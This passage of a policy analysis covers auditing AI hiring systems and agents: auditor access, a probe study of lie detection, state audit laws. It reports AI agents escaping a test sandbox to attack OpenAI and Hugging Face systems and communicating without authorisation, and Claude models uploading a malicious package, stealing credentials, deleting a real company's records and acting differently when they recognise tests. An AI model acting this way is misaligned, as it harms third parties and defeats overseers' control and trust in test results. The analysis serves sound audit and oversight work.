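*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only query a model and see its outputs. The paper argues that this limits auditors in several ways. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can prove that there are no others. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try. And a developer that knows the test can change the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

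With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is usually faster than guessing. They can also look for evidence that a failure is unlikely. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could similarly check whether applicants' sex can be detected from the scoring model's internal state, though Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

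The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, code and the company's own test results. For the scoring software, this may help an auditor more than access to the internals. An auditor who learns that the vendor trained the model on past hires, most of them men, has a good reason to compare men's and women's scores.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk for the company. Auditors have found problems this way. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists audits of the image generator Stable Diffusion, of discrimination in online advertising and of radicalising recommendations on YouTube, all done with limited access. But companies can dispute such findings more easily.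 According to *Access Denied* (2025), arguments over auditors' methods arise largely because they had so little access.

### An experiment that varied access, data and computing power

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much access an auditor needs, and whether other resources can replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and gave the probes different amounts of three resources:

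- **Access** began with the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation, working back from the output towards the input.
- **Data** was the number of queries, or of recorded conversations for the language models.
- **Computing power** was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

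The researchers tested every combination of access level and number of queries 64 times with different random choices, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve joins deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries.

They did this for three audit tasks, measuring the probe's average error on the fairness task and its AUROC on the other two. AUROC here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

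| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Does the reported answer really belong to the auditor's query? | Is the language model lying? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
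| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 4 to 10 points with all but the smaller probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
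| Effect of more computing power | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes | Adds at most 0.035 |

Data and computing power mattered most for the fairness gap because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is getting enough outputs. If software forwards about half of each group, a gap estimated from a simple count of 50 men and 50 women has a standard error of ten percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect the eight-point gap in the warehouse records. With 1,250 of each, the standard error falls to two points.

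The experiment assumed that the auditor drew queries from the same population in which they wanted to measure the gap. An auditor who invents 2,500 applications meets that condition only if the invented applicants resemble the real ones. The employer's own applicant records are therefore the useful data for auditing the scoring software.

The manipulation task simulated a dishonest developer. For example, a company's software might reject a woman with a career gap, but the company reports "forward", the software's answer for a similar applicant without a gap. The researchers chose the substitute applicants so that the model was about as confident in the false answer as in the true one. A probe that saw only "forward" or "reject" did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle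 layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. That last layer probably helped because it keeps traces of which application the model actually processed.

Access was decisive in this task, but it didn't make detection reliable. An AUROC of 0.69 means the probe would pick out the manipulated answer from a pair only 69% of the time, although that average includes probes with very little data. A careless company would be easier to catch, because the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection when the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence.

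For lies, a little internal access helped more than a lot of data. Averaged across the language models, a probe with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With both, the score was 0.98. Using text alone, the probes given the most conversations scored 0.925 on Gemma but only 0.798 on Mistral, so a rule that gave auditors just enough access for Gemma could give them too little for Mistral.

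These scores were for lies that the researchers had instructed the models to tell. When they tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one test, the models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from people who stated a harmful purpose, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. An auditor with every resource in the study could still trust a lie detector that fails on the kinds of lies the audit needs to catch.

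Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, which are much simpler than software that reads work histories. The third used real language models but only one benchmark. Other audit methods might do better than these probes with the same resources. The study also left out documents, training data and logs, which an auditor might receive.

Even so, the results help reconcile the two earlier positions. An employer that wants to know whether its software treats men and women differently should negotiate for complete records rather than access to the model's internals. But an auditor who suspects the vendor of dishonesty needs to see more than the answers the vendor supplies.

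### Why companies refuse

Companies mainly object that access would expose trade secrets and personal information. Goyal and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that outsiders have used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper copies. A hiring vendor also worries that applicants who learned how the score works could tailor their applications to it.

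Casper and colleagues propose ways to protect secrets during an audit. The auditor could run tests through an interface that never releases the model itself, or develop them on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. They add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

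These safeguards would address much of the concern about secrecy, though according to the paper, designing a secure and flexible interface is still an open problem. They would not reassure a company that fears what the audit will find.

### When the audited system is not the one in use

A company could pass an honest audit by giving the auditor a different system from the one it uses. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A hiring vendor could connect the auditor's account to a version of its software that doesn't deduct points for career gaps. The auditor's 200 pairs of applications would then show no effect, while real applicants continued to lose points.

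This can also happen by accident. The vendor might offer its standard settings for testing without realising that the employer has changed them, or retrain the model the week after the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the auditor queries the system in use.

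The auditor can use the employer's logs as a check by picking past applications at random, submitting them again and comparing the new scores with those recorded at the time. If one applicant in ten has a career gap, the chance that 50 random applications include none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the missing deduction would almost certainly show up. Rarer differences need larger samples. If the two versions disagree on only one applicant in 200, the auditor would miss the difference 78% of the time with 50 applications and about 5% of the time with 600.

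For this to work, each log entry has to record the model version, because retraining can change scores for legitimate reasons. The auditor should choose the sample only after the vendor has committed to the version under test. It also helps if the employer keeps the logs, since a vendor that controls both the logs and the audited system could alter both. The auditor can compare some entries with records outside either company's control, such as the rejection emails that applicants received. A mismatch means the audit's result may not apply to the software the employer used, though it doesn't prove dishonesty.

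### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Auditors can have extensive data and still be unable to answer the most important questions because the company has limited what they may investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls and attacked its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices for what Goyal and colleagues call the only external investigation.

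METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents did and why, and that OpenAI chose the dates to cover. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, and the agents' unauthorised communication during training in May.

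The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited the report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning.

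Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers extensive access. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and the contents of a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI staff and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

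The researchers also checked the records against each other, much as an auditor would check a hiring system against its logs. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Their first set of about 285 transcripts had been much less complete, and OpenAI provided the larger set after they reported the gaps.

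But nobody could read that much material in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR admits that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. It also acknowledges that, while writing and editing the report, the researchers considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

The public therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved but little about whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions, which is what a court judging reasonable care would ask about. A hiring vendor could similarly let an auditor examine how its software scored applicants in March but not whether the vendor had ignored a warning in January.

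### What the state rules provide

No state rule required OpenAI to accept the investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not even trigger California's duty to report serious AI incidents, because the law defines those incidents narrowly. Under the rules on hiring software, employers do get some information from the vendor, but mostly as documents.

In California, a vendor must give the employer any facts it has that the employer needs for a risk assessment. Since the assessment doesn't require a test, a description of the software may be enough. Colorado's new act also relies on documentation. An employer would need enough information from the developer to brief its human reviewers, including the software's limitations and the main factors in its output. Those details could help a reviewer reconsider one applicant's rejection, but they would not show how the software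 treats women as a group.

| Audit task | What the auditor needs | Help from California's facts | Help from Colorado's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap between men and women | Applicants' outcomes and sex | Little, unless the vendor has already compared them | Little, unless the stated limitations mention a gap |
| Finding the cause of a gap | Queries, or rescoring by the vendor | Some, if the software's logic includes the deduction | Some, if the main factors include career gaps |
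| Checking that the vendor tested the system in use | Logs, raw scores or internals | A description to compare with the logs | A description to compare with the logs |
| Detecting lies by a language model | Internals, and examples of the right kind of lie | Almost none | Almost none |

If the employer has kept good records, it can do the first task without the vendor's help. It can start on the second by submitting test applications, if its contract allows that. A rejected applicant's expert would normally need a lawsuit to get the records or the access. Neither state's documents would show that a vendor offers one version for testing and uses another, because the vendor writes them.

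An employer can get much of what is missing through its contract with the vendor. Before buying the software, it can ask for the right to resubmit old applications, a log of the model version that produced each score, and notice of each retraining. The vendor could agree to any of these without revealing its source code or the model's internals.

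## Assessing a system that acts as an agent

Suppose that in 2028 the employer replaces its scoring software with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on outside systems. The agent searches job sites for candidates, writes to them, schedules interviews and rejects people. It consists of a general-purpose language model, written instructions (the prompt), and connections to the employer's email, calendar and applicant records. A vendor assembled these parts, but another company built the model and updates it on its own schedule.

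California's form works well for the scoring software, which does one job in one way. It is designed for systems with a single purpose, a defined output, logic that someone can describe, an identifiable moment of decision, and changes rare enough to write up within 45 days. An agent fits none of these conditions well.

### Where the form stops fitting

The employer can still name a purpose, such as filling warehouse vacancies, but an agent with that goal chooses its own steps. If the recruiter asks for five forklift drivers by Friday, the agent might read candidates' social media pages, write to people who had asked the employer not to contact them, or drop the requirement for a certificate. The employer would not have listed these activities because nobody planned them. Its list of the personal information the system uses can be incomplete for the same reason. If a candidate tells the agent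 that she has to postpone an interview because of chemotherapy, the agent now has health information, although the form says the system uses nothing sensitive.

The scoring software's output was a number, so the statistician could count how many men and women reached the cut-off. The agent's output is a series of searches, messages, calendar entries and rejections, and small differences at each step can add up. Suppose its search returns 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

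| Step | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to them | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| It offers an interview | 200 of 500 (40%) | 162 of 450 (36%) | 0.90 |
| It recommends them to the recruiter | 100 of 200 (50%) | 73 of 162 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) | 0.73 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it. Even the overall ratio of 0.73 leaves out people the search never returned. If the agent searched for "continuous warehouse experience", it may have excluded most women with career gaps before the count began. The statistician would have to run a broader search to find them.

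To describe the scoring software's logic, the employer wrote that it compared applicants with past hires. For the agent, the employer could quote the prompt, but the prompt does not show how the model weighs one candidate against another. The agent can also write out its reasons for each rejection, but those may not be what produced the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2026 after some of its models attacked real computer systems during tests. The models had written that their targets were part of a simulation, so Anthropic first reported that they appeared to have believed this. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

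An employer could borrow the investigators' method, which was to restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it saw, and check whether its actions changed. For one model, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous, which cast doubt on the reason it had given. If an employer's agent rejected a woman with a two-year career gap, the employer could restart it just before that decision with the gap removed. An agent may act differently each time, so the employer should run both versions repeatedly. If the agent rejects her in 45 of 50 runs with the gap and 20 of 50 without it, the gap strongly affects the outcome, whatever reason the agent gave.

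The moment of decision is also harder to find. The scoring software rejected people at the cut-off, but an agent can exclude someone through a search term, a message it never sends, or an interview slot that a parent without childcare cannot accept, and it may never record a rejection. If a recruiter chooses among ten finalists, the employer can say that a human made the decision, even though the agent has already excluded everyone else.

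California's 45-day deadline is workable for software that a vendor retrains once or twice a year. The agent changes whenever the model company releases a new version, the vendor adds a tool or the recruiter edits the prompt. Someone had to alter the scoring model to change how the old software treated career gaps, but the recruiter can recreate the deduction in the agent by adding "prefer people with a steady work history" to the prompt. If the recruiter edits the prompt every week, the agent will go through six more versions before the write-up of the first is due.

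Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that findings from audits of the companies that build the most capable models can become misleading within days or weeks. Findings about a hiring agent are at least as vulnerable to this, because the agent is affected by those companies' changes as well as by changes the vendor and the employer make.

### How the state definitions apply

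California's rules have no separate category for agents or language models. In an earlier draft, the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, defined artificial intelligence and gave large language models as an example. It later deleted the definition, and a commenter warned that companies might claim their automated decisions were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that its definition of automated decisionmaking technology already covers tools that use AI. An agent that rejects applicants without human review therefore falls within the rules, whatever kind of model it uses.

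Colorado's new act is harder to apply. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. It also excludes technology that communicates with consumers in plain language, provided that the technology is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and that an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. A general-purpose chatbot with such a policy is outside the act until someone configures it to recruit. An employer that does so cannot rely on the model company's policy to keep its agent outside the act, because the employer's configuration breaks the first condition.

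Some of the agent's activities may still fall outside the act, because the legislature also excluded certain kinds of decision. Routine scheduling and the communication of decisions do not count, provided they do not materially influence who gets the job. "Search" does not count either, and the act attaches no such proviso to it. The table gives the likely treatment of each activity:

| What the agent does | California | Colorado |
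|---|---|---|
| Searches profiles and passes over most of them | Applies if passing someone over is a hiring decision and nobody reviews it | Unclear |
| Writes to candidates and answers questions | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply, unless the exchange affects selection |
| Schedules interviews | Probably does not apply, unless the schedule shuts someone out | Same |
| Ranks finalists for the recruiter | Does not apply if the recruiter's review is real | Applies if the ranking affects the outcome |
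| Rejects people | Applies if nobody reviews the rejections | Applies if the agent chose whom to reject, but not if it only sends out the recruiter's decisions |

The legislature probably had search engines in mind, since "search" appears in a list with advertising, marketing and content moderation. An employer could still argue that the word covers an agent looking through job sites. An applicant's lawyer could reply that the search results limit whom the employer can interview, and under the act, output can materially influence a decision by "constraining" it. The attorney general can settle this by rule.

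Either reading has awkward results. If searching is exempt, the employer can move most of its screening into the search without telling anyone. If it isn't exempt, the employer may have to send an explanation within 30 days to everyone the agent passed over, because the act's definition of a consumer includes people whose opportunities a business evaluates. If an agent examined 20,000 Coloradans' profiles and wrote to 400, the employer could have to send 19,600 explanations, mostly to people who had never heard of the employer.

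It is also unclear who must supply the employer with documentation. A vendor that sells the agent for hiring counts as a developer, but it has to describe the categories of training data only "to the extent known", and it may know very little if it bought access to someone else's model. The model company counts as a developer of a component only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for such uses, and the act exempts a company that does not actually know what its component is now part of.

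If the employer assembled the agent itself, there might be no developer under the act, because the act generally exempts businesses that build a system for internal use and the company that made the model may have had no involvement in hiring. The employer would still owe applicants notices, explanations and human review. But it would owe some of the details that applicants can request, such as the types and sources of the data used, only to the extent that a developer gives it the necessary information.

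Colorado's rules on updates are more useful. A developer must tell its customers within a reasonable time about any update likely to materially affect the system's performance in its intended use, including changes to model parameters and default settings. It must also keep version identifiers and records of changes for three years. These records would help an auditor work out which version rejected a particular person. But the duty to report updates falls on developers, so it doesn't cover the recruiter's weekly edits to the prompt. The act also doesn't require anyone to repeat a test after an update.

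### What an assessment of an agent would contain

An assessment of the agent would need to record what it can do and how it behaves over a whole task. The employer's entries might look like this:

| Item | What the employer could write |
|---|---|
| Permissions | May read two job sites, send email from one address, change one calendar and read applicant records. May not delete records, open other websites or see payroll. We attempted each forbidden action on May 2, 2028, and all of them failed |
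| Whole-task tests | 300 invented candidates, followed from the first search to an interview or a rejection, and 30 vacancies that the agent cannot fill without breaking a rule |
| Repeated trials | 50 of the candidates run ten times each, with small changes of wording |
| Group comparison | Selection rates at every step and overall, and paired runs with and without a career gap |
| Logs | Every search, message, calendar change and rejection, with the time and the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
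| Irreversible steps | Rejections wait 24 hours for the recruiter's approval; no more than 50 messages a day |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, prompt, settings or tools, and after any serious incident |

The employer has to check the agent's permissions by trying them. According to the instructions in Anthropic's tests, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. An inventory of permissions copied from the instructions would have been wrong about the most important one. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. If an employer leaves similar gaps, its agent may treat anything it can reach as permitted.

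Whole-task tests matter because a system's parts can behave differently in combination. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a system from one component alone. A language model that answers questions about employment law perfectly might still email the wrong Maria Lopez when it has to use an address book and meet a deadline. The tests should run on copies of the employer's email, calendar and records, so that no real candidate receives a message.

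The impossible vacancies test what the agent does when it cannot succeed honestly. Suppose the test database contains only three qualified forklift drivers and the recruiter asks for five. A good agent reports that it found three, while a bad one might invent a certificate or contact a candidate who asked not to hear from the employer again. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test.

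Logs have to record the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. One of Anthropic's automated monitors read the models' reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The logs also have to be complete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of past tests and found three incidents. It found the fourth only after coming across a set of records that the first search had missed.

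Limits on irreversible steps reduce the harm from failures that testing misses. The agent can redraft a message or move a provisional booking, but it cannot recall a rejection that a candidate has read. Requiring the recruiter to approve every rejection helps only if the recruiter actually reviews them, which the employer can check by planting errors in some of them. A daily cap on messages limits the harm even if the recruiter is inattentive. If a bad edit to the prompt goes unnoticed for three days, an agent limited to 50 messages a day can send at most 150 bad ones.

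### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the agent handles all 300 invented candidates without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The employer can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5%, but not one of 1%, which would mean about 50 failures in 5,000 applications. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 applications. If no runs fail, the employer can estimate the upper limit by dividing three by the number of runs. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

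The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that the invented candidates resemble real ones, and that the tester recognises every failure. The last assumption can easily fail. A tester who checks only whether the right people got interviews will not notice if the agent used someone's medical information along the way.

Whether the runs are independent matters even more. Suppose the 300 runs consisted of 30 candidates tested ten times each, and the agent treats a given candidate the same way every time. The employer then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. At that rate, there could be up to 475 failures in 5,000 applications.

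An employer might instead test each step separately and multiply the results. If handling a candidate takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905, or about 90%

About 480 of 5,000 applications would then contain at least one error. A vendor that advertised "99.5% accuracy" could be describing this agent truthfully.

This figure depends on the assumptions that every step must succeed, that each step has the same success rate, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. If errors were not independent, the share of tasks that succeed could range from 90%, if no two errors fell in the same run, to 99.5%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its errors would complete about 95% of tasks correctly. The employer can avoid these assumptions by testing whole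 tasks and counting how many succeed.

Retesting after every change is expensive, since repeating the 300 runs after each weekly edit to the prompt would take 15,600 runs a year. The employer could use 50 runs for a small edit and all 300 for a new model, but 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Fifty runs would probably reveal an edit that made the agent reject everyone, but not one that raised its failure rate from 1% to 2%.

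### How consistent the models are

Published accuracy figures usually come from a single try at each question, which can hide inconsistency. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four at each question.

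| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than seven points in single-try accuracy, but by 29 points when all 16 tries had to be right. An employer that chose its agent's model by single-try accuracy would see little difference between the two.

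Assuming that repeated tries at the same question are independent can be misleading. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would be right on all 16 only 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to get the same questions wrong every time and the rest right every time. The assumption works better across different questions. The model had a 97.5% chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row. If questions were independent, it would do this for four different questions about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), which is close to the measured 92.4%. An employer with 300 runs available should therefore test 300 different candidates to estimate the failure rate, and use repeated trials to find out whether the agent treats the same person the same way.

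Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly answering the other three correctly. So an employer that adds a second model to check the agent's work cannot assume that two models with 1% failure rates will both fail in only one case in 10,000.

Changing a setting can alter consistency far more than accuracy. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering, its single-try accuracy fell by three percentage points, to 94.9%, while its chance of being right on all 16 tries fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. A vendor could reduce its costs this way without changing the model or the prompt, so the employer's retesting rule has to cover settings too.

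These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads text applications should do better than one that works from pictures of web pages. Volunteers who worked without a calculator or other aids got 91% of a comparable set of questions right on one try, but nobody measured whether they could be right 16 times in a row. The study therefore does not show that an agent would be less reliable than a recruiter.

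The models also answered each question in one turn, without tools, so the study did not measure how agents perform. Kelly and colleagues cite other research on this. Rabanser, Kapoor and others (2026) found that agents' consistency on several benchmarks had improved more slowly than their overall accuracy, and Kwa, West and others (2025) found that agents completed tasks much less reliably as the tasks got longer. Both findings suggest that a long recruiting task needs its own repeated trials.

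Good tests are hard to write, even for simple questions. After confirming that people could solve 251 families of questions, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of them, often because a question was ambiguous, a reference answer was wrong or a variant had changed the task. An employer testing an agent has to decide the right outcome for a candidate with an unusual career, and reasonable recruiters may disagree about it. If the employer doesn't check its reference answers carefully, it may count the agent's correct decisions as failures or its failures as successes.

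### Whether test results carry over to use

Anthropic's incidents show that a developer can test extensively and still be surprised. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation, but the models could reach the real internet. They worked on their tasks for 10 to 34 hours per run.

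In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then corrected itself and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck.

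Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier tests, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this severe. A recruiting agent could make the same kind of mistake as Opus 4.7, with far less dramatic results. It might find two people with the same name, choose the wrong one because that person is easier to reach, and reject them for a job they never applied for.

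Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real settings from the lower rate.

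These results may not apply directly to hiring, because the models were following instructions to attack computer systems and lacked the safeguards that accompany the released versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did. The account is also Anthropic's own, though the company has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

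But Anthropic's broader conclusion, that building tests representative of a system's behaviour in use is still an open research problem, applies to agents of any kind. A model's developer has more data about its behaviour and more access to its internals than any employer could negotiate. If the developer can't reliably predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations, an employer can't do so by testing it on 300 invented candidates.

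Employers may not hear about such incidents either. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's reporting duty for AI developers centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it. A developer may therefore not have to report a model's misbehaviour during a test, even if the same model runs a recruiting agent.

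### What an employer could measure now

Several parts of an agent assessment need only existing methods, careful records and enough runs. Others raise questions that nobody yet has an accepted way to answer:

| Measurable now | No accepted method |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent can take a forbidden action | How to foresee every harmful use of its permitted actions |
| Selection rates by group among people the search returned | Whom to count as passed over when anyone with an online profile could be a candidate |
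| How often removing a career gap changes the outcome | Whether the agent's written reasons are what produced its decision |
| The failure rate in test cases, with an upper limit | How well that rate predicts failures in use |
| Whether a new version does worse on the same tests | Which changes are too small to invalidate earlier results |

A regulator would already learn more from the measurable items than from the form California requires, which an employer can complete without running the system. A state could require these measurements without waiting for researchers to work out how to measure the rest. But it would have to choose an acceptable failure rate, and it can't determine by testing whether 50 mishandled applications in 5,000 are too many. That depends on what happened to the 50 people and on how many applications the recruiter mishandled before the employer began using the agent.

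An employer can get some evidence about whether its test results carry over to real candidates by introducing the agent gradually. For the first 500 real candidates, the agent could propose each message and rejection, and the recruiter could decide whether to send it. Suppose the agent made no serious mistakes with 300 invented candidates but makes 12 with the 500 real ones, a rate of 2.4%. If its true failure rate were 1%, the highest rate consistent with the test results, it would make 12 or more mistakes less than 1% of the time. The employer would have good reason to think that the invented candidates were too easy or too unlike the real ones, and could add the 12 cases to its tests.

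Gradual introduction is much less useful for catching rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 applications has only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500, so the employer should keep the daily cap and the delay on rejections even if the agent makes no mistakes at the start.

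## Independent verification in state law and whether it can produce real evaluation

Outsiders have little reason to trust an employer's tests of its own recruiting agent, however careful those tests are. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Virginia passed acts about independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that might check such tests. Illinois and California also passed acts that make certain AI companies hire an auditor. None of these acts requires an employer to hire an auditor merely because it uses AI to recruit, but they will shape who offers audits, what those audits examine and how much weight courts give them.

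### The laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed two of California's acts on September 9, 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, are free of their clients' control, and can assess the risks of a system in operation. A client may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

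California's SB 813 offers companies a modest legal benefit for undergoing an audit but does not require one, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version offered much stronger protection, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a state-approved body had certified the system at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

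The other act, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. The final act has no such waiting period, so an auditor could join the client within days of finishing.

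AB 1405 also requires auditors to disclose what they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. The New York City auditor that said tools had "passed," although it lacked demographic data for most applicants, would have had to report the missing data. But the act deems licensed accountants' reports sufficient if they cover the required subject and follow the accounting profession's own standards.

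The auditor gives the report to the client, and neither act requires anyone to publish it. The registry will list auditors' qualifications and procedures, and IVOs will send the state yearly reports on their methods and changes in their funding. A rejected applicant could therefore learn how an auditor usually works but not what it found at a particular employer.

Connecticut authorised a pilot programme in SB 5, which the governor signed, and the legislature then passed a substantially similar version in HB 5222, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AI companies can choose whether to have their products verified. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model and sponsored SB 813, says verified companies will receive a seal of approval and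 "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot.

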